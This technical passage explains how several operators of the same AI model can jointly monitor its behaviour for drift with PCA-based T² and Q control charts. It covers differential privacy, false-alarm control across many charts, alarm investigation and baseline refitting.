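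Huang and colleagues use these bounds to estimate the false-alarm rate. They first convert Q to a nearly normal variable, using the same transformation as the Jackson–Mudholkar limit. They then derive a bound, η, on how far errors in Q and the eigenvalues can move this variable. The change in the false-alarm probability is approximately the probability that a standard normal variable lies within η of the limit. At a nominal rate of 0.5%, the limit is 2.58. If the error always raises the variable by η, the false-alarm rate rises to 0.66% for η = 0.1 and to 1.9% for η = 0.5.

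### A test on 41 network links

Huang and colleagues tested this on Abilene, a US research network that connected universities. They used one week of traffic volumes on its 41 links, measured every ten minutes, giving 1,008 windows. The model kept four components, and the nominal false-alarm rate for Q was 0.5%. A monitor on each link sent a new value to the coordinator only when traffic left a band around its recent average. Otherwise the coordinator assumed traffic had stayed at that average.

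The width of the band depends on a tolerated *relative eigenvalue error*, the root-mean-square error divided by the root-mean-square eigenvalue. At a tolerance of 1.5%, the monitors withheld more than 90% of their measurements. The system missed about 4% of anomalies and had a reported false-alarm rate of about 6%.

The 4% is the share of the 77 known anomalies that the system missed, and the 6% is the share of its alarms that were false. Seven of the anomalies were real ones that the centralised method had found and the researchers had checked by hand, and the other 70 were artificial. If each anomaly lasted one window, the system detected about 74 of them and raised about five false alarms. The week had about 930 normal windows, so the usual false-alarm rate, which is the share of normal windows that raise an alarm, was about 0.5%, the same as the nominal rate.

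The result is encouraging, but testing on the seven real anomalies can't reveal faults that the centralised method also missed. A tolerance of 1.5% can allow large relative errors in the residual eigenvalues, because the largest eigenvalues dominate the average. In the insurer's model, this tolerance corresponds to an error of 0.02, which is 0.8% of the largest eigenvalue but 10% of the smallest.

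A follow-up, *Communication-Efficient Online Detection of Network-Wide Anomalies*, instead sets a tolerated increase in false alarms and searches for the widest band that stays within it. The researchers added 60 anomalies and 60 harmless bursts of traffic to the Abilene data. They defined the false-alarm rate as the share of harmless bursts that raised an alarm, so it is not comparable with the earlier 6%. With a tolerance of 5 percentage points, the monitors again withheld over 90% of the data, and the error rates were almost the same as with complete data. The method takes η from the largest value in a set of simulations, so the increase in false alarms could still exceed the tolerance.

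This kind of filtering saves bandwidth but does not protect privacy, because a monitor sends only the unusual values, which may disclose the most.

### What a shared covariance matrix can reveal

Suppose each row of an operator's table describes one conversation. One column is 1 if the user mentioned a cancer diagnosis, and another is 1 if the model refused to answer. In the sum of products Σxxᵀ, the entry for these two columns is the number of conversations where both happened. If it equals the number of conversations that mentioned a cancer diagnosis, anyone who knows that a particular customer mentioned one also learns that the model refused to answer.

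Two versions of the same matrix can reveal even more. If an operator removes one faulty window and sends new sums, subtracting the new Σxxᵀ from the old one gives xxᵀ for that window. This determines x up to sign, and the difference between the old and new sums of x determines the sign.

Secure aggregation hides each operator's contribution but not the total. If only one operator changes its data between two refits, subtracting one total from the other reveals the change. If the only change is that an operator joins or leaves, the difference is that operator's entire summary. Encrypted PCA has the same limitation because the parties still see the final components.

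Components alone can also disclose who is in the data. *Analyze Gauss* (Dwork, Talwar and colleagues, 2014) constructs tables in which each person's row contains a hidden code. Any sufficiently accurate leading component would allow someone who knows the codes to identify a person in the table. These tables have far more columns than rows, so the attack is not practical against 100 metrics and thousands of conversations. The construction proves, however, that no method can always give both accurate components and strong privacy.

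### Adding noise to the covariance

*Differential privacy* limits how much one record can affect a published result. If two datasets differ in one record, the probability of any set of results under one must be at most e^ε times its probability under the other, plus δ. A smaller ε means stronger privacy. With ε = 1, the factor e^ε is about 2.7, and δ is usually tiny, such as one in a million.

The method in *Analyze Gauss* adds noise to the covariance matrix:

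1. Cap the length of each record x at 1 by shortening any longer ones.
2. Compute the sum Σxxᵀ.
3. Add independent normal noise to every entry on and above the diagonal, with standard deviation √(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε. Copy these entries below the diagonal, so that the matrix stays symmetric.
4. Divide by the number of records and find the components. Any calculation on the noisy matrix is free of further privacy cost.

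For ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the noise in each entry has a standard deviation of 5.3. For p metrics, the spectral norm of such a noise matrix is about 2√p times the standard deviation of an entry, so for 100 metrics it is about 106. With 10,000 records, the noise in the covariance is 106/10,000, or about 0.011. Each record is a vector of length at most 1, so the 100 eigenvalues add up to at most 1 and average at most 0.01. The noise is therefore at least as large as the average eigenvalue. With a million records, the noise falls to about 0.0001.

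The formula assumes that one record changes the sum by at most 1. This is correct if one dataset has one more record than the other, as in the paper's abstract. But in the paper's formal definition, the datasets differ in the contents of one row, and replacing a record with a perpendicular one of the same length changes the sum by √2. Under that definition, the noise with 10,000 records should be 0.015.

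Other papers use different noise formulas. *Differentially Private Preconditioned Power Iteration Method for Principal Component Analysis* (2026) has ln(2/δ) instead of ln(1.25/δ), which makes little difference. *Robust and Differentially Private Principal Component Analysis* (2025) multiplies the noise by six for data centred on their own mean, which gives 0.064 instead of 0.011. It also divides the data by the length of the longest record, so one extreme record can rescale the entire matrix. The noise does not account for this, so operators should fix the cap on record length in advance. The formula in *Federated Principal Component Analysis* (2019) also grows with the number of metrics, and in this example it would add about 500 times as much noise to each entry as *Analyze Gauss* does.

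### Why the Q limit fails before the components do

Suppose 100 metrics have five large principal components with a variance of 0.08 each, and the other 95 components share a total variance of 0.1, or about 0.001 each. With 10,000 records and the privacy noise described in *Analyze Gauss*, the retained subspace rotates by less than about ten degrees, because the eigengap of 0.079 is much larger than the noise.

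The residual eigenvalues should all be about 0.001, but the privacy noise spreads them from about −0.009 to +0.011 and makes roughly 40 of the 95 negative. These eigenvalues are variances, which cannot be negative, so the noisy matrix is no longer a valid covariance matrix.

The sum of the residual eigenvalues, θ₁, stays close to 0.1 because positive and negative errors mostly cancel, but the sum of their squares, θ₂, becomes about 25 times too large because squared errors accumulate. With Box's approximation, the 1% limit for Q rises from 0.14 to 0.34. Q normally averages 0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.015, so even a fault that doubled it would raise no alarm. Replacing the negative eigenvalues with zero raises the limit further, to about 0.42, because it also inflates θ₁.

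An operator can avoid this by using the shared components but setting the Q limit from its own held-out windows. These windows never leave the operator, so they need no noise. The operator should also use them to estimate the variances for T².

Researchers have tried to keep the noisy matrix valid by adding only positive noise, but this does not protect privacy. Sarwate (2017) withdrew one such method in *Retraction for Symmetric Matrix Perturbation for Differentially-Private Principal Component Analysis, ICASSP 2016* and explained the error. If a dataset contains a record x, every possible result is at least as large as xxᵀ in every direction. Without x, smaller results are possible, and any of them would prove that x was absent. Sarwate adds that many datasets are too small for differential privacy to be practical.

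Newer methods reduce the noise but mainly help with the large components. *Optimal Differentially Private PCA and Estimation for Spiked Covariance Matrices* (2024) first publishes a noisy version of the leading subspace, then a noisy covariance matrix of the scores within it. For five components, this second matrix has 15 distinct entries, compared with 5,050 in the full covariance matrix. This works for T² but doesn't provide the residual eigenvalues needed for Q. The method in *Gap-free Differentially Private PCA for Gaussian Data* (2026) does not require an eigengap, but its error bound is a fraction of the largest eigenvalue. In the example above, an error of 1% of the largest eigenvalue would be 0.0008, almost as large as a typical residual eigenvalue.

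### Protecting a conversation, a user or an operator

Dwork and colleagues protect one row of the table, assuming that each row describes one person. In an operator's table of daily windows, a row averages thousands of conversations, and one person may appear in many rows. The operators therefore have to decide what counts as a record before they can calculate the noise.

Suppose five insurers contribute 100 windows each, every window averages 10,000 conversations, and the list of 100 metrics for each conversation has a length of at most 1. Replacing one conversation moves a window's average by at most 0.0002. The insurers subtract a publicly agreed reference value from each average and cap the length of the result at 0.05. Its typical length is 0.02, so the average eigenvalue is about 0.000004. The noise for ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶ is then:

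| What the noise protects | Largest change in Σxxᵀ | Noise in the shared covariance | Noise divided by average eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|
| One conversation | 0.00002 | 0.000004 | 1 |
| One user with up to ten conversations | 0.0002 | 0.00004 | 11 |
| One insurer's entire baseline | 0.25 | 0.05 | 13,000 |

Protecting single conversations is barely feasible, and only if the insurers retain only components well above the average. Protecting a user takes ten times as much noise, and protecting a customer who writes every day for months takes even more. Noise that hides a whole insurer would make the model useless. Secure aggregation is a better way for five competitors to hide their refusal rates from each other, with noise added to protect their customers.

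The total noise also depends on who adds it. If a trusted server adds it once to the combined sums, the amounts in the table are enough. If each of five insurers adds the full amount to its own sums, the total noise is √5, or about 2.2, times as large. With secure aggregation, each insurer can instead add noise with half the full standard deviation. An insurer can subtract its own noise from the result, but the noise from the other four still adds up to the full amount (√4 × ½ = 1). The noise from all five is 1.12 times the full amount. If two insurers collude, however, the other three provide only 87% of the full amount.

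### The cost of refitting and publishing

Every release of a noisy covariance weakens the privacy guarantee. If the insurers refit the model monthly and keep all the old windows, a conversation from January affects 12 releases by the end of the year. Twelve releases with ε = 1 guarantee only ε = 12 by simple addition, and e¹² is about 163,000. For the 12 releases together to give the same protection as a single release, each needs √12, or about 3.5, times as much noise.

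Dwork and colleagues describe a method for frequent refitting that adds noise to sums over blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and more consecutive records, then builds each new total from a few blocks. With 512 daily refits, each window belongs to only ten blocks, and the noise in a total is at most about 9.5 times that of a single release. Adding fresh noise to every total would require 23 times the noise of a single release.

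If each refit uses only new windows, each conversation affects only one release. This happens automatically when the provider replaces the model and the insurers collect a new baseline, although a user who remains a customer appears in both the old and new baselines.

Refitting the components less often protects privacy better but can make the charts worse at detecting drift. In the Abilene follow-up, anomaly detection was considerably worse when the components were updated only daily or weekly than when they were updated every ten minutes. The loss may be smaller for AI behaviour, which may change more slowly than network traffic, so the insurers should measure it on their own data before choosing a schedule.

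Publishing the chart itself also weakens privacy. Finkbeiner and Scheerer point out in *Differentially Private Runtime Monitoring* that one input can influence many published values. In a MEWMA with a smoothing weight of 0.1, a window has a weight of 10% on the first day, 9% on the next and 8.1% on the day after, so an operator that publishes every value discloses information about that window repeatedly.

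If an operator has to publish T², it can add noise from a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails than a normal one. For ε = 1, the scale of the noise must equal the largest change that one person's data can cause in T². If that change is 2, a chart with two components and a limit of 9.2 gives false alarms in about 3% of normal windows instead of 1%. To return to 1%, the operator would have to raise the limit to 11.8, and the chart would detect fewer faults. *Differentially Private Communication of Measurement Anomalies in the Smart Grid* (2024) makes a similar correction for a test statistic that detects bad data in power grids.

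Sometimes an outsider needs to check an alarm. *Differential Privacy for Regulatory Compliance in Cyberattack Detection on Critical Infrastructure Systems* (Ramanan, Islam and Alugula, 2025) considers utilities that report cyberattacks to a supervisory body but do not want to disclose their sensor data. Each utility publishes a noisy covariance matrix and noisy residuals, from which the supervisor can recalculate the alarm. Both releases add error, so the test needs a new limit. Insurers that only use the charts internally can avoid this error by not releasing the chart values.

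### Private change detection

Most research on private monitoring adds noise to a running statistic instead of the baseline. *Sequential Change Detection with Differential Privacy* (Xie and Zhang, 2025) does this for a CUSUM chart, which sums *log-likelihood ratios* and restarts from zero whenever the sum becomes negative. Each ratio measures how much more probable an observation is after a known change than before it. The private version adds Laplace noise to the sum at every step and to the limit once, at the start, and publishes only the time of the alarm.

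The cost depends on s, the largest possible difference between the log-likelihood ratios of two observations. For a long average run length (ARL) without a change, the average delay after a change is at most about

ln(ARL) / (h × I), where h is ε/(2s) or 1, whichever is smaller

and I is the average log-likelihood ratio after the change. An ordinary CUSUM has the same formula with h = 1. Privacy therefore costs almost nothing in the long run if ε is at least 2s, but below that level, halving ε doubles the bound on the delay.

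Xie and Zhang simulated 10,000 runs per setting. For a shift of 0.2 in the mean of a Laplace distribution (s = 0.4), delays at ε = 0.8 and ε = 1 were close to those of an ordinary CUSUM. Smaller values of ε lengthened the delays, especially when the required ARL was long. For a shift of 0.5, the delay at ε = 2 matched that of the ordinary CUSUM.

The results for normal data are weaker than they look. The log-likelihood ratio for such data has no upper bound, so Xie and Zhang allow the privacy guarantee to fail with probability δ, which they set to 0.1. For a shift of half a standard deviation, ε must then be at least 4.4 to avoid a longer detection delay in theory. If δ were one in a million, ε would have to exceed 10, which is very weak privacy. Their guarantee also averages over random values of the protected record, so it is weaker than the standard definition, which holds for every possible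 record.

An earlier online method, from *Differentially Private Change-Point Detection* (2018), adds twice as much noise to the statistic and four times as much to the limit. It had much longer delays in all of Xie and Zhang's comparisons. *Private Sequential Hypothesis Testing for Statisticians* (2022) found that a general-purpose noisy threshold gave extremely poor error rates in a standard sequential test. An operator should therefore simulate the false-alarm rate of its own private chart, because a proof of privacy does not establish how often the chart will be wrong.

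In *Sequential Change Detection for Multiple Data Streams with Differential Privacy*, Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026) extend the method to several data streams, which could belong to different insurers. They keep a separate CUSUM for each stream, add the CUSUMs together, and then add noise to the total and the limit. If a change affects several streams at once, the total combines the evidence from all of them.

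The gain depends on how many insurers the change affects. For an ARL of 1,000 and weak privacy, the paper's bound requires a limit of about 16 for one stream and 26 for five. If a change affects all five insurers equally, the total rises five times as fast towards a limit 1.6 times as high, so detection takes about a third as long as with one insurer's own chart. If it affects only one insurer, detection takes about 60% longer than with that insurer's own chart. The shared chart is therefore useful for detecting changes in the model, but each insurer still needs its own chart to detect local faults.

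Both methods assume that the distributions before and after the change are known. An insurer can estimate the first from its baseline but rarely knows what the next fault will look like, which T² and Q do not require. The privacy guarantees also protect only one observation at one time. For an insurer, that observation would be one window, so the guarantees would not cover a customer's data across many windows.

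When people or operators don't trust a server with their raw data, they can each add noise before sending it. *Locally private online change point detection* (2021) shows that the detection delay then grows in proportion to 1/ε², so halving ε makes the delay four times as long. In *Shewhart-Type Charts for Masked Data*, Shah, Hussain and colleagues apply a related idea to ordinary control charts. Producers randomly mask sensitive measurements before sharing them, which is meant to give them less reason to falsify the data. Neither these charts nor the private CUSUM methods monitor T² and Q together, so their delays and error rates are only a rough guide to how private versions of the two charts would perform.

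## Running the charts across operators and acting on an alarm

Suppose 50 operators run the same AI model, and each keeps a T² chart and a Q chart with a false-alarm rate of 0.27%. If all 100 charts are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm on a given day is

1 − (1 − 0.0027)¹⁰⁰ = 24%

That makes about 99 false alarms a year across the group. Each operator gets about two a year from its own pair of charts, so an operator that watches only those charts does not have to correct for the other 49 operators. The correction matters to anyone who responds to alarms from the whole group, such as the provider or a team the operators share.

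If one news story changes what customers ask about at every operator, the charts are not independent. The expected number of false alarms per year stays the same, but they come in clusters.

### Limiting false alarms over many charts

The simplest correction is a stricter limit on every chart. To keep the daily chance of any false alarm at 1%, each of 100 independent charts needs a false-alarm rate of 1 − 0.99^(1/100), or about 0.01%. *Decentralized causal-based monitoring for large-scale systems* (Paredes, Yang and Reis) uses the same formula for groups of variables in simulated industrial networks. The stricter limit slows detection. For a T² chart with two components and known parameters, the limit rises from 11.8 to 18.4, and the chance of detecting a shift with a squared scaled distance of 10 falls from 45% to 16% per window.

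Another approach controls the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false alarms among all alarms. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure does this for one round of tests:

1. For each of m charts, calculate the p-value, which is the probability that normal data would give a value at least as high.
2. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
3. Find the largest r for which the r-th p-value is at most rq/m, where q is the chosen false discovery rate.
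4. Raise an alarm on the r charts with the smallest p-values.

With 100 charts and q = 1%, a chart that shifts alone must have a p-value of 0.01% or less to raise an alarm, the same threshold as under the stricter limit. If 20 charts shift together, the threshold for each is 0.2%.

While nothing has changed, every alarm is false, so a false discovery rate of 1% per day does not mean that 99% of alarms are real. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, prove that any procedure with a finite ARL has a worst-case false discovery rate of 100% if the user stops at the first alarm. In their simulation of 100 unchanging data streams, one Benjamini–Hochberg method had a false discovery rate of about 5% at each time they checked, as intended, but gave at least one false alarm within 400 time steps in 91% of runs.

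Their remedy is to divide the permitted error by the length of monitoring. For a 5% error over 400 steps, they run the procedure at 0.0125%. They tested this with a running statistic for each stream,

M = (previous M + 1) × L

where L is how many times more probable the new observation is after the change than before it. In the test, the mean of 10 or 50 of the 100 streams rose by half a standard deviation at step 101. The delay is the average number of observations until a method flagged 80% of the changed streams together:

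| Method | Runs with a false alarm when nothing changed | Delay, 10 streams change | Delay, 50 streams change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction for the number of streams | 97% | 61 | 68 |
| One stricter limit for all streams | 3% | 104 | 112 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg limits | 3% | 85 | 77 |

The last two methods gave equally few false alarms, but the Benjamini–Hochberg limits detected changes faster, especially when many streams changed. All three methods were given the size of the shift in advance, which operators usually do not know.

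Operators may also join or leave the group. *Sequential Change Point Detection with FDR Control in Reconfigurable Sensor Networks* (2025) presents a method that controls the false discovery rate when sensors come and go. When Dandapanthula and Ramdas tested its basic rule, it had delays of 77 and 68 observations and gave a false alarm in 6% of unchanged runs. The method's guarantee holds at times fixed in advance, so it does not cover a group that acts at the first alarm.

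The group can instead start from the number of false alarms its staff can handle. If they accept one a month across 100 charts, each chart needs an ARL of about 3,000 days. This is the most practical approach for MEWMA and CUSUM charts, whose alarm probability changes from window to window. The group simulates all the charts together and raises the limits until the mean time to the first false alarm reaches the target. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026) points out that an ARL for each stream controls roughly how many false alarms occur in a given period, while the false discovery rate controls their share of all alarms. Operators with a fixed staff probably care more about the number of false alarms than about their share.

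### Combining the operators' evidence

A joint chart can detect drifts that are too small for any local chart. Suppose L operators each subtract their own mean and then average their vectors for the day. If the operators are independent and share the covariance Σ, the average has covariance Σ/L. For a drift δ common to all of them, the squared scaled distance becomes

δᵀ(Σ/L)⁻¹δ = L × δᵀΣ⁻¹δ

If the drift affects only one operator, the average moves by δ/L, and the squared scaled distance becomes

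(δ/L)ᵀ(Σ/L)⁻¹(δ/L) = δᵀΣ⁻¹δ / L

With ten operators, averaging therefore multiplies the squared distance of a common drift by ten and divides that of a local drift by ten.

The group could also raise an alarm when the largest local T² is too high, or when the sum of the local T² values is. The table shows the chance of an alarm in one window for ten operators with two retained components and known parameters. Each method has a false-alarm rate of 1% for the whole group, and the operators' squared distances add up to 20 in every row:

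| Drift (squared scaled distance at each affected operator) | T² of the average | Largest local T² | Sum of local T² |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten, same direction (2) | 94% | 17% | 56% |
| Five, same direction (4) | 61% | 28% | 56% |
| One (20) | 8% | 81% | 56% |
| All ten, half of them in the opposite direction (2) | 1% | 17% | 56% |

A provider's model update usually reaches every operator, so the average across operators detects it best. A new system prompt, a broken tool or a different group of users affects one operator, so the largest local statistic is more sensitive to it. An update can still leave the average nearly unchanged if it shifts operators in opposite directions, for example by making the model refuse more medical questions and fewer legal ones.

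The group should run the average chart and the local charts together. If each kind gets half of the 1% false-alarm rate, the chance of detection is still about 90% for the common drift in the first row and about 75% for the drift at one operator. Secure aggregation can supply the daily average without revealing any operator's vector. To check the largest statistic, each operator can compare its own T² with an agreed limit and report only whether the T² exceeded that limit. The same approach works for Q if the group averages the residual vectors and multiplies the resulting Q by the number of operators.

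Published simulations with running statistics show the same pattern. Liu, Zhang and Mei (2016), in *Scalable SUM-Shrinkage Schemes for Distributed Monitoring Large-Scale Data Streams*, simulated 100 streams and set each method to give one false alarm per 5,000 time steps. The table shows the average delay in time steps:

| Streams that change | 1 | 5 | 10 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest local CUSUM | 23.3 | 14.4 | 12.4 | 9.5 | 8.7 |
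| Sum of local CUSUMs | 52.1 | 14.7 | 8.7 | 2.9 | 2.0 |
| Sum of the amounts above a threshold | 25.2 | 11.1 | 8.4 | 5.2 | 4.4 |

The thresholded sum leaves out streams with little evidence of change, which mostly add noise. It detects a change in one stream nearly as fast as the largest statistic does, and a change in many streams much faster. Sums of CUSUMs also work well when an update reaches operators on different days, because each stream's evidence accumulates separately. *Sequential multi-sensor change-point detection* (2012) proposes running two detectors in parallel, one for changes in a small share of the streams and the other for a large share.

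A joint alarm does not identify the affected operators. Evidence from other streams can show that something has changed, but it cannot prove that a particular stream has. When Dandapanthula and Ramdas set several methods to the same ARL and shifted 25 of 50 streams by 0.4 standard deviations, the sum of CUSUMs raised an alarm after 8 observations, while their own method, which also has to identify a changed stream, took 27.

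The advantage of averaging shrinks if operators' normal variation is correlated. With a correlation of 0.2 between any two of the ten operators, the variance of the average is 0.28 times that of one operator, not 0.1 times. Averaging multiplies the squared distance of a common drift by 3.6 instead of 10. If the group ignored the correlation, the T² chart of the average would give a false alarm on 19% of days instead of 1%. The group should therefore estimate the covariance of the average directly from past daily averages.

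### Checking the data and repeating the window

An operator should check the data pipeline first, because a logging fault is easy to find and can look exactly like drift. The operator can check whether the number of conversations is normal, look for missing hours and duplicate records, and confirm that nobody changed a metric's definition, the judge model or the embedding model. It then recomputes the behaviour vector from the original logs.

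If the alarm remains, the operator tests the next window against a 5% limit, which works better for confirmation than the original 0.27% limit. A lasting shift with a squared scaled distance of 10 has an 82% chance of exceeding the 5% limit in any one window, but only a 45% chance of exceeding the 0.27% limit. A false alarm passes the second test only 5% of the time. The second test does not help with a fault that lasted one day, which the operator has to look for in that day's records.

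### Finding the metrics behind an alarm

A contribution plot shows how much each metric adds to the statistic that raised the alarm. A metric's contribution to Q is its squared residual, and these contributions add up to Q. To find a metric's contribution to T², Nguyen Duy and colleagues divide each retained score by a multiple of its normal standard deviation, multiply the result by the metric's weight in that component, and add the products over the components.

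The metric with the highest contribution is not always the cause. Take the insurer's model with four metrics and two retained components, and suppose answer length rises by three standard deviations while everything else stays at its mean:

| | Length | Lists | Tool calls | Citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed value | 3.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Value reconstructed by the model | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
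| Residual | 1.5 | −1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Contribution to Q | 2.25 | 2.25 | 0 | 0 |

Q is 4.5, above its limit of 2.4, but half of it comes from the share of answers with lists, which has not changed. Longer answers normally contain more lists, so the model reconstructs a rise of 1.5 in both metrics, which leaves a residual in each. Paredes and colleagues call this spreading of residuals across metrics the "smearing-out" effect of correlation-based methods.

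The T² formula has the same problem. Answer length and list share have equal weights in both retained components, so the formula always gives them equal contributions, whichever one changed. The operator should therefore check the observed values alongside the contributions. Here, they show that only answer length is unusual. If answer length were 1.5 above its mean and list share 1.0 below, neither value would stand out, and the operator could conclude only that the relation between the two had changed.

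There is little evidence that contribution plots find true causes in federated systems. In the semiconductor test by Nguyen Duy and colleagues, local and joint models attributed one faulty product to different companies. The dataset records only whether a product passed its quality test, so nobody can check which model was right. They found the plots for their second dataset too crowded to compare. An operator with many metrics can add up the contributions within groups, such as all embedding coordinates or all tool metrics.

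### Comparing operators and test prompts

The operator next asks whether the other operators have shifted in the same direction, and whether the shared test prompts give different results:

| Other operators | Shared test prompts | Where to look first |
|---|---|---|
| Shifted | Shifted | The provider's model or the software around it |
| Shifted | Unchanged | An event that affects users everywhere, or a model change that the prompts do not cover |
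| Normal | Unchanged | The operator's own system prompt, tools, settings or users |
| Normal | Shifted | The test itself, or an update that has not reached everyone |

When one operator has an alarm, the group should average the other operators' scores and test whether the average has moved in the same direction. Checking only whether the others also had alarms can miss a drift they all share. If an update causes a drift with a squared scaled distance of 2 everywhere, each local T² chart with a 1% limit has only an 8% chance of detecting it. After an alarm at one of ten operators, the other nine charts would all stay below their limits 45% of the time.

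Some groups may agree to share only alarms. In *Learning Unknown Interdependencies for Decentralized Root Cause Analysis in Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, Mohanty, Ramanan and Gebraeel (2026) use alarms to trace faults between connected industrial sites. Each site checks its data against two models, one based only on its own data and another that has also learned how other sites affect it. If both models raise an alarm, the fault probably began at that site. If only the local model does, the effect probably came from elsewhere. They warn that a pair of alarms at a single moment cannot confirm the source.

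The method assumes that no hidden cause affects several sites at once, so it could mistake a provider's unannounced update for several local faults. Results from the shared test prompts would help rule this out.

### Reading the records and deciding

Only the affected operator can read its users' conversations, and a small random sample often won't show what changed. If refusals rise from 2% to 4%, 50 random conversations will contain about one extra refusal. The reviewer should select conversations in which the suspected metrics are unusual, mix them with similar ones from the baseline period, and judge them without knowing which are which.

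The operator can then repair its own system, report the problem to the provider, suspend the model, accept the change, or record a false alarm, sometimes before it has finished investigating. Feng and colleagues stress that in medicine and other safety-critical settings, monitoring should minimise people's exposure to a faulty model. An operator whose model gives medical advice could switch to an earlier version or to human staff while it looks for the cause.

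### When to refit the model

After an announced model change, the old baseline no longer defines normal behaviour. The operators should keep scoring new windows against it for a few days to see what has changed, then decide whether the new behaviour is acceptable before making it the new baseline. Until they have enough windows for a new fit, they can keep the old components and re-estimate only the means. This works if Q, calculated with the new means, stays within its usual range. If Q leaves that range, the relations between the metrics have changed as well, and the operators need a completely new fit.

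Slow change is harder to handle because automatic refitting can hide it. Suppose a metric rises by 0.02 standard deviations a day, and the operator automatically refits its mean to the last 100 days. The baseline mean then lags by about 50 days, so the metric never appears to be more than about one standard deviation above it. After a year the metric has risen by 7.3 standard deviations, possibly without a lasting alarm. Operators should therefore refit only after someone has judged the accumulated change acceptable. They should also keep the first accepted baseline and compare every new one with it.

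The new baseline must exclude windows that are still under suspicion. Suppose ten of 100 baseline windows contain a fault of three standard deviations along component 3 in the insurer's model. If the insurer includes them, the variance along that component rises from 0.30 to 0.54, and the Q limit rises from 2.4 to about 3.8. The chance of detecting the same fault in a later window then falls from about 61% to 23%.

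A refit also needs its own test before anyone relies on it. *A Continual Validation, Updating, and Decision-Making Framework for Self-Adaptive Digital Twins* uses a bootstrap test on blocks of consecutive data to check whether an updated model predicts better than the old one before it goes into use. For control charts, operators can run the old and new versions side by side on held-out windows. They should adopt the new version only if its false-alarm rate is close to the intended rate and it still detects the faults the old version found. All operators then have to switch to it on the same day.

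### Acceptance tests with known drifts

Before using the charts, the operators should add drifts of known size to real baseline data and measure how long the charts take to detect them. Adding a number to the behaviour vector tests only the statistics. It is better to change the conversations, for example by replacing 2% of the answers with refusals or using answers from an older version of the model, because the changed conversations then pass through the same logging, scoring and averaging as real ones.

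The tests should include several sizes of drift, because a single large fault makes every method look good. Paredes and colleagues tested ten fault sizes, with 100 repetitions each, in networks of 50, 100 and 1,000 variables. Separate charts for connected groups of variables detected single faults better than one chart for the whole network, especially in the largest network. Operators need to test the same range of sizes with drift at one operator, at half of them and at all of them. The tests should also include sudden and gradual changes, in both the retained and the residual subspace.

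Each test should compare the joint charts with local charts, which use only one operator's data, and with a central benchmark fitted to the merged data. If the operators may not merge real records even for a test, they can use synthetic conversations. Any difference between the joint and central results beyond rounding comes from a software error, an approximation or privacy noise. The comparison with local charts shows whether cooperation was worth the effort.

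Detection delays are comparable only at equal false-alarm rates. Dandapanthula and Ramdas set the limits for their joint-alarm comparison on one set of runs without a change, then checked them on fresh runs of the same kind. With a target ARL of 1,000, the ARLs measured on the fresh runs were between 955 and 1,058. They also reported how often each method raised an alarm before the change, because an early false alarm can otherwise be mistaken for fast detection.

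The standard deviation of run lengths is about equal to their mean, so 100 runs estimate the average run length (ARL) with a standard error of about 10%. For an ARL of 100 windows, that takes about 10,000 unchanged windows. Operators don't have that many daily windows, so each has to simulate them by drawing blocks of consecutive days from its baseline. For joint charts, the simulation should draw the same dates at all operators to preserve the correlation between operators.

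### A checklist for reviewers

- Do all operators calculate every metric in the same way, and do they record changes to judge and embedding models?
- Has someone checked that the model's behaviour during the baseline period was acceptable?
- Did each operator test its limits on later windows that it had not used in the fit?
- How many false alarms a year does the whole group expect, and who will investigate them?
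- Does the group watch for drifts common to all operators as well as drifts at a single one?
- How long do the charts take to detect each size of drift, compared with local charts at the same false-alarm rate?
- If the joint results differ from the central benchmark, can the operators explain why?
- Who can suspend the model, and can they do so before anyone has found the cause?
- Do the refitting rules exclude suspicious windows and preserve the first accepted baseline?
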